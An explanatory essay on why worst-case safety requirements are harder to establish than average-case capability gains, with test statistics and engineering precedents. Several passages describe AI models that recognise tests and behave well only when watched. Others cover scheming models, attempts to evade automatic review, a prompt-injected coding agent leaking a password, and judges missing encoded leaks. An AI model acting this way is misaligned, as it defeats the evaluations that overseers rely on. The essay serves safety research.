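# Average-case capability gains and worst-case safety requirements: what the difference means for automated AI research

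## Average performance and ruled-out failures as research goals

In automated AI research, AI agents think up methods, run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. Developers have used these agents for both capability research, which makes models better at tasks, and safety research, which tries to stop models from doing harm. The two often need different evidence. Most capability work succeeds if a model does better on average, while much safety work succeeds only if someone can rule out a particular failure, which is sometimes very rare.

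A coding agent is a language model that reads a software repository, edits files and runs commands until it finishes a task. Suppose an update raises the share of tasks an agent completes from 50% to 60%. A few hundred test tasks are enough to detect a gain of that size. Suppose the same agent also has the password to its owner's customer database, and the owner needs to know that it leaks the password in fewer than one run in a million. A few hundred runs without a leak are almost no evidence of that.

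The higher success rate is an average-case goal. It concerns mean performance over a distribution of tasks, so a success on one task can make up for a failure on another. The limit on leaks is a worst-case requirement, which means that a given failure must never happen, or must happen less often than some very small stated rate, so no number of well-written patches makes up for a leaked password. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish the two cases by their stakes. They want good average performance where no single action can be catastrophic, and they want to avoid the worst failures where one can be. This distinction does not exactly match the one between capability and safety. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), for example, is a safety problem, and lowering its average rate is a sensible goal.

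Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws two distinctions between mainstream AI research and alignment research (the work of keeping a system's objectives and behaviour compatible with human values). The first is that mainstream research has to show that a system can do something, while alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure. The second is that mainstream research optimises the average, while alignment research has to bound the worst outcomes. A study can meet one of these alignment requirements and miss the other, for instance by looking for the absence of a hazard but reporting only a mean score against attacks. Navaie notes that most of AI might call a 99.9% success rate excellent, whereas in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. This argument depends on how severe the failures are,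 since an agent that botches one task in a thousand is still very good, but one that leaks the password that often is unusable. The usual comparison is civil aviation, which has a target of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per flight-hour. Navaie takes from it only the principle that more severe failures call for more evidence, because alignment has no actuarial record from which to set such a number.

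A limit of one in a million also needs an answer to the question "one in a million of what?" The failure rate is the probability that one run, on inputs from a stated distribution, produces the specified failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* writes it as

$$P_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

where $x$ is an input, $D$ the distribution it comes from, $M(x)$ what the model does with it, and $C$ a judge: the program, model or person that labels each output as a failure (1) or not (0). Change $D$ and the rate changes, with the model untouched. The same coding agent may have one leak rate in private repositories and quite another where it reads bug reports from strangers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often twelve language models produce runaway output. Their estimates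 varied substantially with the prompt distribution as well as with the model, and they warn readers not to take the figures for rates in actual use.

Chance also enters when the model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can give a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, therefore treat the inputs that elicit harm and the spread of outputs for a single input as separate axes. They also point out that at a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means one harmful output a day on average. The coding agent would then leak at least once on about 63% of days, so it is reasonable for the owner to ask for a rate below one in a million.

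### Three senses of "worst case"

In a 2021 post, *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris complained that researchers conflate several different reasons for assuming the worst. Three senses of "worst-case thinking" matter for automated research.

In the every-input sense, a model passes only if it behaves acceptably on all inputs in some set ($C(M(x)) = 0$ for every $x$), including inputs that nobody would meet by accident. This sense is the natural one when someone is looking for the failure. An attacker who wants the password can plant instructions in a public bug report, try a thousand wordings and keep the one that works. It makes little difference how rare that wording is among ordinary bug reports, unless it is too rare for the attacker to find. According to the Alignment Research Center, one weakness of training a model on the failures that testers have found is that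 users may later search harder than the testers did.

The every-model sense concerns training methods, because the same method could produce many different networks that fit the data and reach the same scores. Two coding agents that both complete 60% of their tasks might behave differently the first time they have access to a real password. Some theoretical alignment researchers therefore propose a method and then try to tell a plausible, detailed story in which it produces a model that deceives its developers. If they succeed, they drop the method without waiting to observe the deception. Shlegeris defends this practice well by comparing it to cryptography, where researchers assume an eavesdropper on every message because a scheme that is secure under that assumption also works in milder conditions. But he warns that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training,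 is not an adversary. For a forecast of what training will produce, how common bad models are among those that training can find matters much more than whether one exists somewhere in the space of possible models. If half of the models that training can find were fine, he says, the chance of a good outcome would be a half.

In the low-rate sense, the claim is that a finished model's failure rate on one fixed input distribution is below some tiny number. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies this version under the name low probability estimation. Given a formally specified input distribution, the task is to estimate the probability that the model's output has some yes-or-no property, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. This set-up has no attacker, but it is relevant to worst cases because the input distribution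 may later change, which can make a formerly negligible failure much more likely.

These claims differ in how many failures they allow. Suppose the coding agent could meet $10^{12}$ different inputs, all equally likely. A failure rate of one in a million would satisfy a fairly strict low-rate requirement but still leave a million inputs that make the agent leak, and an attacker needs only one. The claims also need different evidence. A single bad input refutes an every-input claim, and random runs can't prove one unless they cover the whole set. Random runs can in principle support a low-rate claim if there are enough of them. Tests on any single model can't establish an every-model claim, because that claim is about the method that produced the model.

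### The automated research loop

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a clear example of automated search, a loop in which AI agents propose methods, test them and build on the ones that score best. The researchers assigned each of ten alignment failures to a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The failures included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse).

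A run starts with four "librarian" agents surveying the literature. Five research agents then work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up the top one as a short paper, which the system freezes before any result exists. A monitor reads the code and rejects any that uses benchmark data or copies behaviour from a stronger model. The agent then trains a small target model for about half an hour on one GPU and submits it to a separate evaluator, which returns a score. The result goes on the leaderboard with a snapshot of the code, and the agent starts again in a fresh session with only a memory file of what it has tried. The run stops after 48 hours or when the scores stop rising. An agent cost roughly \$4 an hour, compared with the \$150 an hour paid to the study's human researchers for ideas.

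The score is worth a closer look. For each benchmark $b$ it is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b},$$

where the baseline is the untrained target model's score and 1 is perfect. The agents climb the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves any one of them at its baseline gets zero overall. On all ten failures the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. That is real progress on safety, from a loop that could as easily have been raising scores in arithmetic.

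The loop depends on the leaderboard, which an agent reads to decide whose code to extend. If the candidates were not ranked, the agent would have no reason to extend one rather than another. The score can be a noisy proxy, but better methods have to score higher often enough for hill-climbing (keeping the changes that raise the score) to make progress. If the same loop were applied to the leaked password, the untrained agent would almost certainly leak nothing in a few hundred test runs, so its baseline would already be 1 and the fraction's denominator would be zero. A simpler score, such as the share of clean runs, would not help much, because nearly every candidate would tie at 100%, whether it halved the true leak rate or doubled it. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and gave that as one of their reasons.

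In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" domains, they use a clear metric, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, they ask fuzzier questions (was this a good experiment, does the hypothesis fit the data, is the mathematics right), but they can check their answers with experiments and formal methods. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, as in philosophy or futurism. The categories depend on the available checks rather than the kind of cleverness involved, so Einstein's work on relativity does not count as conceptual research, because its predictions and mathematics could be tested. Capability research has plenty of metrics and some normal science. Carlsmith places much of alignment research in normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating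 that part. He worries most about the conceptual part, which includes threat models and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

A leak rate is hard to place in this scheme. It has the form of a number-go-up problem, and the Alignment Research Center recommends tail risk as a research problem partly because the quantity is mathematically well defined and success at estimating it is relatively objective. But ordinary tests don't show changes in the leak rate, so they give an automated research loop almost no signal to improve on.

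### Two other reasons why safety research may automate more slowly

Rare failures are one possible reason for automated safety research to lag behind automated capability research. There are at least two others, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish between them.

One difficulty is the lack of a clear criterion for success. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that code, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks give automated researchers a graded signal, while properties such as non-deception or corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction from humans) are hard to define, let alone score. Some of the open questions are conceptual, such as how a system should act when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions. Carlsmith's concern about conceptual research applies to these questions. Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder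 than you think* (2026), also warn that automated work on them could produce badly misleading safety assessments even if no AI is trying to sabotage it.

The other explanation is that the decisive test is too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin's note for colleagues on the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute, observes that more direct feedback is often less safe to obtain. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show how it behaves in the body. Capability researchers can move towards more direct tests in small steps. A developer who wants an economically productive AI can train it to grow a virtual trading wallet, then a real one, then the value of a whole company, risking more each time but getting useful feedback throughout. For alignment,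 the most direct feedback would come from deploying a misaligned superintelligence and updating its weights after a catastrophe. Safer substitutes are suspect because a system trained on human evaluations may learn only to produce research that looks good to the evaluators. Carlsmith makes the related point that a capability team can try again after a failed training run, but there may be no second try after a flawed safety case.

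Griffin says his argument depends on whether anyone can find alignment tasks whose feedback is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. That may in turn depend on how smoothly models change from one generation to the next. The argument keeps its force if capabilities jump, but it is much weaker if each model resembles its predecessor, because experience with today's systems is then decent evidence about tomorrow's.

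The leaked password has neither problem. The criterion is clear, since the password either appears in the log or does not. The test is harmless, since the developer can plant a fake password in a sealed-off copy of the system and run the agent there for a week. The leak is hard to detect only because it is rare. By contrast, every run produces evidence about whether the agent's redesign of a large codebase was wise, but people disagree about what that evidence shows. The agent might also abuse full control of its owner's servers nearly every time it had the chance, but the owner would not want to find out by handing over control.

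In real cases, the same failure can be common in deployment but rare on the test distribution, meaning the inputs and conditions of the test. Lermen notes that a model cannot fake a high score in mathematics but can behave well because it has noticed a test. The Alignment Research Center sees some hope in this case, because a deceptive model will probably misjudge, on rare occasions, whether it is being watched. Its failure rate under test should therefore be higher than an honest model's, though detecting the difference would require measuring very small rates.

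These problems therefore need different remedies. Neither a sharper definition of a leak nor a safer test would help the owner of the coding agent. More runs would help, though they cost money, and so might ways of finding or estimating rare failures without waiting for them to occur. Extra runs may not help at all with conceptual questions or with tests too dangerous to run. So the case for or against automating safety research depends a good deal on how much of safety research's lag behind capability research comes from rare failures, and on where researchers can close that part of the gap.

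## What a test sample can show about a rare failure

How many runs the owner of the coding agent needs depends on what the runs have to show. Researchers usually want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true success rates of the two versions, or their true failure rates. The textbook formula for the number of tests on each version (each "arm", in the language of clinical trials) is

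$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The term in square brackets measures the noise in the results, and the denominator is the square of the difference between the versions.

If an agent goes from completing 50% of its tasks to completing 60%, the bracket is 0.49 and the denominator is 0.01, so $n$ is about 385. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 tests per arm are enough. If an update instead halves the agent's leak rate, from one in a million to one in two million, the bracket shrinks to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$, but the denominator shrinks much further, to $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$, so $n$ rises to about 47 million per arm.

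When a system has a small failure rate $p$, detecting that a fix has halved it takes roughly $47/p$ tests of each version. That is enough tests to produce about 47 failures from the old version and 24 from the new one, however small $p$ is. Choosing the best of many candidate fixes takes even more tests.

Test samples can be too small even for failures far more common than one in a million. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a model that responds harmfully to 1% of test prompts. Detecting a fall to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per arm. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, would detect it only about 23% of the time, and none of the eight test suites that Kaur examined would detect it 80% of the time.

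### The rule of three

The owner may not care whether the agent has improved, only whether its leak rate is below the limit. That is an easier question. If the agent leaks with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. When this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising fluke, so the largest rate that fits the record reasonably well is the one that solves

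$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is nearly $-p$, so after $n$ independent tests with no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is $p \approx 3/n$. This is called the rule of three. To put the limit at one in a million, the owner needs about 3 million tests with no failure.

| Failure rate | Clean runs that put the 95% upper limit there | Runs per arm to detect a halving |
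|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 4,670 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 470,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 47 million |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the same exact counts for the first two rates and adds that the trials must be independent and come from the conditions of actual use. The rule of three slightly overstates the limit for very small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing AI evaluators, records no false alarms in 20 independent checks and reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, where the rule would give 15%. The evaluator passed because this limit was below the 20% tolerance the protocol had fixed in advance, but the result is no guarantee for types of case outside the sample.

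A 95% limit means that an agent with a higher leak rate would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the limit. The test also often fails agents that meet the owner's requirement. An agent that leaks on average once in two million runs meets it, but has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million runs without a leak. An agent would need a leak rate of about one in 28 million to have a 90% chance of passing. If one leak occurs, the owner needs about 4.7 million runs in total, with no second leak, to support the same claim.

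### Clean records in published tests

In 2025 Schoen and colleagues published a study of training against scheming (roughly, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers do not share). *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports that the study found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of an anti-scheming version of OpenAI's o4-mini model. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the misgrading rate is about 0.11%. Over a million uses, that is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 1,070 failures.

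The result is evidence against a high failure rate. A model that misgraded 1% of the time would almost never have produced it. But a model that failed 100 times in a million would still get through 2,800 runs without a failure about three times out of four. At ten failures in a million the chance is 97%, and at one in a million it is 99.7%, so the test could hardly distinguish those two rates. Wu and Hilton note that when the true rate is far below $1/n$, the average of $n$ samples is almost always zero, whether the rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

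Reichherzer and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write safer code. The task was to compare two secret tokens without revealing anything about them through how long the comparison takes, and the model failed if it wrote an ordinary equality test. Neither the original model nor the retrained one typically failed in two thousand runs, so a sample of that size usually couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had.

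Developers often publish such results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Reichherzer and colleagues, the card for GPT-6 Astra puts attempts to get round automatic review at 0.0% of samples. The upper limit this sets on the true rate depends on the number of samples. Zero in 300 gives a limit of 1%, while zero in 300,000 gives a limit of one in 100,000. The card for OpenAI's earlier o1 model is more informative, reporting that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 responses, enough to estimate the rate of flags to within about 15%.

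A reader who knows the number of failures and the number of tests also needs to know what counts as one test. According to the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Kaur calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Users would encounter the rate per response, but nobody can work that out from the published figures. In the nine public disclosures that Kaur reviewed, only one measure came with exact numbers of both harmful results and tests.

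Repeated or similar prompts also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If test prompts come in families of $m$, and results within a family have correlation $\rho$, a common correction divides the number of tests by $1+(m-1)\rho$. If 2,800 runs consisted of 112 scenarios with 25 runs each, and the correlation was 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 820 independent runs, and the upper limit would rise from 0.11% to roughly 0.36%. Kaur warns that this correction is only a first approximation, but similar prompts do make a clean record easier to obtain by luck.

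Safety benchmarks are still useful despite these limits, and Kaur argues against dismissing them as worthless. If 299 test runs produce no harm, that is decent evidence that the harm occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, and most existing suites are large enough to provide it.

### Cost, changed conditions and the strict worst case

When people say that more samples cannot certify a model as safe, they may mean that the runs would cost too much, that the test differs from real use, or that the requirement allows no failure on any input. A larger budget would solve only the first of these problems.

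At a dollar a run, testing the coding agent 3 million times would cost \$3 million, and if each run takes ten minutes, a thousand copies of the agent would finish in three weeks. A large developer could afford that. Testing against a limit of one in a billion would cost \$3 billion at the same price per run. Cheaper runs make much lower rates practical to measure. Wu and Hilton measured rates as low as one in a billion by putting about 4.3 billion random inputs through language models of one to four layers, where each run produced a single token (a word or part of a word).

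Each update to an agent calls for more testing, because 3 million clean runs of last month's version are evidence only about that version. More severe harms also call for more tests. By Kaur's reckoning, a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially considers a given failure rate and half that rate equally likely, should ask for 915 clean tests when the higher rate is 1%. The same reasoning gives about 9.2 million tests when the higher rate is one in a million. The alternative is to leave the testing to users. At a million runs a day, customers would match the owner's 3 million test runs in three days, and they would be using real passwords.

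A difference between the test distribution and the deployment distribution (the inputs and conditions the agent meets in use) is harder to correct for. Suppose that hostile bug reports appear in one test run in 100,000, and that the agent leaks the password in 5% of the runs where it meets one. Its leak rate under test is then one in two million, which meets the owner's requirement. After release, people learn that the agent holds a valuable password, and hostile reports appear in one run in a hundred. The leak rate is now one in 2,000, or 500 leaks per million runs.

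As Kaur points out, a clean test therefore sets no limit on failures in deployment without an assumption that links the distribution of test inputs to that of deployment inputs. One such assumption is that no input is more than $K$ times as common in deployment as in the test, in which case the deployed failure rate is at most $K$ times the tested one. In the example $K$ is 1,000, so a limit of one in a million under test becomes one in a thousand in deployment. With an attacker there may be no usable $K$, because the wording that finally works might have had practically no chance of appearing in the test.

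Kaur also compared two well-known sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, which shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

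A model that can recognise tests increases the difference between tests and real use, because its behaviour then depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. Suppose the agent recognises 99% of test runs and never leaks in those, while in the remaining 1% it behaves as it would in real use. Only 30,000 of the owner's 3 million test runs then provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the leak rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the agent recognises every test, clean runs set no limit, however many there are. The owner will rarely know what share of tests the agent recognises.

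Kaur applies a point from information theory to this problem. If a model settles on a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, every later result reflects that policy. Ten thousand more runs may describe the policy in great detail, but they cannot reveal more about the model's safety than the choice of policy does. To learn more, testers need runs that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or another kind of evidence.

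The strict worst case is out of reach for a different reason. Suppose again that an agent could receive $10^{12}$ equally likely inputs, and that exactly one of them makes it leak. Three million random runs would have about a three-in-a-million chance of including that input. Even $10^{12}$ random runs would miss it 37% of the time, because some inputs would come up more than once and others never. Testing every input would show whether any causes a leak if the agent always responded the same way to the same input, but language has far too many possible inputs for that. Wu and Hilton's small models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about $7 \times 10^{46}$ possible ten-token prompts.

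Many language models also choose each token at random from a distribution that gives every token at least a tiny probability. Such a model has some chance of producing any text, however harmful, unless the sampling procedure or something outside the model blocks it.

### Mistakes by the judge

The discussion so far has assumed that the judge, which labels each run as a failure or not, makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs, which would be good enough for most uses. If the agent leaks once in a million runs, there will be about 1,000 false flags for each real leak, and more runs do not improve the ratio. In 3 million runs, the judge would raise about 3,000 false flags, and that number would vary by about 55 by chance, so three real leaks would not noticeably change the total. To find the leak rate from the count alone, the owner would need to know the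 judge's false-flag rate to within about one in a million, which is as hard as measuring the leak rate itself.

The same caution applies to the o1 figure. If the deception monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 100 of the 170 flags would be false.

A person can read the 1,000 flagged logs, though, and discard the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to deal with, because nobody reads the other 999,000 logs. If the judge catches 80% of leaks and misses the rest at random, the owner can compensate with 25% more runs. But judges tend to miss particular kinds of failure. A program that searches the logs for the exact password will miss it every time the agent writes it backwards or encoded, so even a billion runs with no flagged leaks would provide no evidence about leaks of those kinds.

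The rate a test measures also depends on what the judge counts as a failure. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline responses, will find a higher rate, and that this can make an unmeasurable failure measurable. For example, the owner could count the runs in which the agent opens the password file for no good reason. This may be the better test, but the owner can draw conclusions about leaks from it only if they know how often such runs end in a leak.

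### Precedents in safety engineering

Engineers worked through much of this in the 1990s, when software was taking over critical functions in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they thought that budgets rarely allowed for more than ten copies.

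Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment to extrapolate how a program's reliability improves as testers fix its bugs. The failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the common bugs early, so those that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except another long run without failures.

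Butler and Finelli allow an exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only about 16 days of testing. This helps with software that people seldom use and can test quickly, but less with an agent that serves a million requests a day.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, concluded that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. The lower figure follows from the rule of three. To show a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour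 would take over twelve years to cover that distance. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are more common. RAND puts the American rate for 2015 at 78 per 100 million miles, so by the same rule cars would need to drive only about 4 million miles without an injury.

Engineers can also require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for British nuclear power under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability needed. The owner of the coding agent could similarly filter everything the agent sends out. If the agent and the filter each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, a leak gets through once in a million runs. Without assuming independence, *R-BED* gives a range of zero to one in 1,000 for the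 rate at which both fail. Independence is a risky assumption. When separate teams wrote versions of the same program, reliability improved much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found that faster, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. This made it more important that the test set-up and the judge of the results be trustworthy. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit on what tests can support, which some readers had attributed to them. The strength of a claim that tests can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget, so a limit for aircraft software does not carry over to a coding agent.

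### What prior evidence can add

One objection to these numbers is that the owner knows something about how the developer built the agent, and that this knowledge should reduce the number of runs needed.

Littlewood and Strigini put this in Bayesian terms, where an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test record. For an observer with no useful prior belief, a program that has run for time $t_0$ without failing has a probability

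$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of lasting a further time $t$. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Applied to the coding agent, this means that an owner who wants to be 95% sure of a clean next million runs needs 19 million clean runs first. A strong prior belief can replace most of them, but then it has to carry most of the weight. In one of their examples, the observer requires a median time to failure of a million hours and will test for only a thousand, and has to believe in the million more or less from the start.

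Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to keep a role in such arguments, because people can rarely be certain of a reliability claim. But even a small doubt can dominate the result. An expert who is 99% sure that the leak rate is below one in a million, and has no idea what it is if that belief is wrong, must allow for a chance of up to 1% that the next run leaks.

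Tests are good at reducing that kind of doubt, because high failure rates show up quickly. Suppose the owner has sound reasons to be 90% sure that the agent cannot leak the password at all, and no idea how often it would leak if those reasons were wrong. If that unknown rate is $p$, then after $n$ clean runs the chance that the next one leaks is

$$\frac{0.1\,p\,(1-p)^n}{0.9+0.1\,(1-p)^n},$$

which stays below about $0.04/n$ whatever $p$ is. About 40,000 clean runs therefore bring the chance below one in a million. This is a claim about the average over the owner's uncertainty, so it differs from the 95% limit of the rule of three, but it may be the claim the owner wants, and it takes far fewer runs than 3 million. Littlewood and Strigini saw the value of this kind of belief by 2011, when they described good engineering practice as evidence that a system is free of faults altogether, rather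 than evidence for some particular small failure rate.

One possible source of the owner's 90% is the record of the method that produced the agent. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight leak-proof agents in a row would therefore give the owner the 90%. But somebody would have to have established that each of the eight was leak-proof, and the ninth would have to resemble them in whatever made them safe. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products. In 2011 they still complained that people had collected little hard evidence on whether recommended practices work, including how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

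For the password, the system's design may be better evidence than the developer's record. If a small separate program logs in to the database and the password never enters the agent's files or context, confidence that the agent cannot leak it depends mainly on that program, which an engineer can read. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of separation because simple, isolated parts are easier to evaluate. The separation protects the password, but it would not stop the agent from misusing data it needs for its work.

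## How far capabilities research also depends on rare failures

Capability researchers need some failures to be rare too, because an agent's mistakes compound over a long task. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete it 80% of the time, it needs a per-step reliability of

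$$0.8^{1/100} \approx 0.9978,$$

or about one mistake in 450 steps. A 10,000-step task at the same 80% allows only one mistake in about 45,000.

Developers do not have to measure such a rate directly, though. Suppose a fix raises an agent's per-step reliability from 99% to 99.78%. By the usual formula for comparing two versions, a developer who tests single steps needs about 1,560 of them per version to detect the change. A developer who tests whole 100-step tasks needs only about 17 per version, because the success rate rises from 37% to 80%. Those 17 tasks contain 1,700 steps, so they save no computing time, but the developer has 17 results to check instead of 1,560. Mistakes that are rare per step cause frequent task failures, which a leaderboard can show. Doing the same for a leak that happens once in a million runs would require bundling roughly a million runs into each test.

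The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Real agents often notice a mistake and fix it. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the evaluation non-profit METR, attributes the growth in what agents can do mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes doesn't help with the password, because the agent can't undo a leak the way it can repair a broken build.

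### The gap between 50% and 80% time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It runs an agent on over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it crosses 80%. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. In February 2026, using a newer set of tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, though a correction in March lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours.

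Compounding alone would produce a smaller gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If failures occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ would be $2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be 32% of $h$.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, as METR estimated it | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
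| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (before the correction) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |

A likely reason for the wider gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Longer tasks also aren't always harder for a model. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a forum discussion of METR's estimate, points out that the model solved a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours but about half of those of four to sixteen hours. The commenter also suspects that a few failures on tasks shorter than a minute can greatly lower a model's 80% horizon.

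So the gap shows that agents still fail fairly often on tasks well within their usual range. But it is weak evidence about rare failures, because an agent at its 80% horizon fails one time in five. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on methodological choices and on any broken tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two curves already considered give very different 99% horizons. A constant failure rate would put it at about four minutes, while METR's type of curve, extended from the 50% and 80% points, would put it at about seven seconds. Extended to a failure rate of one in a million, METR's type of curve gives a horizon of about a microsecond, which is far shorter than any real task.

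METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly. That may well hold at 99% reliability. It is much more of a guess for a failure rate of one in a million, because the causes of very rare failures may have little to do with those of failures that happen one time in five.

Even common failures are getting hard to measure on long tasks. METR's newer task set, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. If a model solved all 31, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for such tasks would still be 9%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. She explains that the set contains few very long tasks, that METR often has to guess how long they take a person,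 and that the best models now solve nearly all the tasks.

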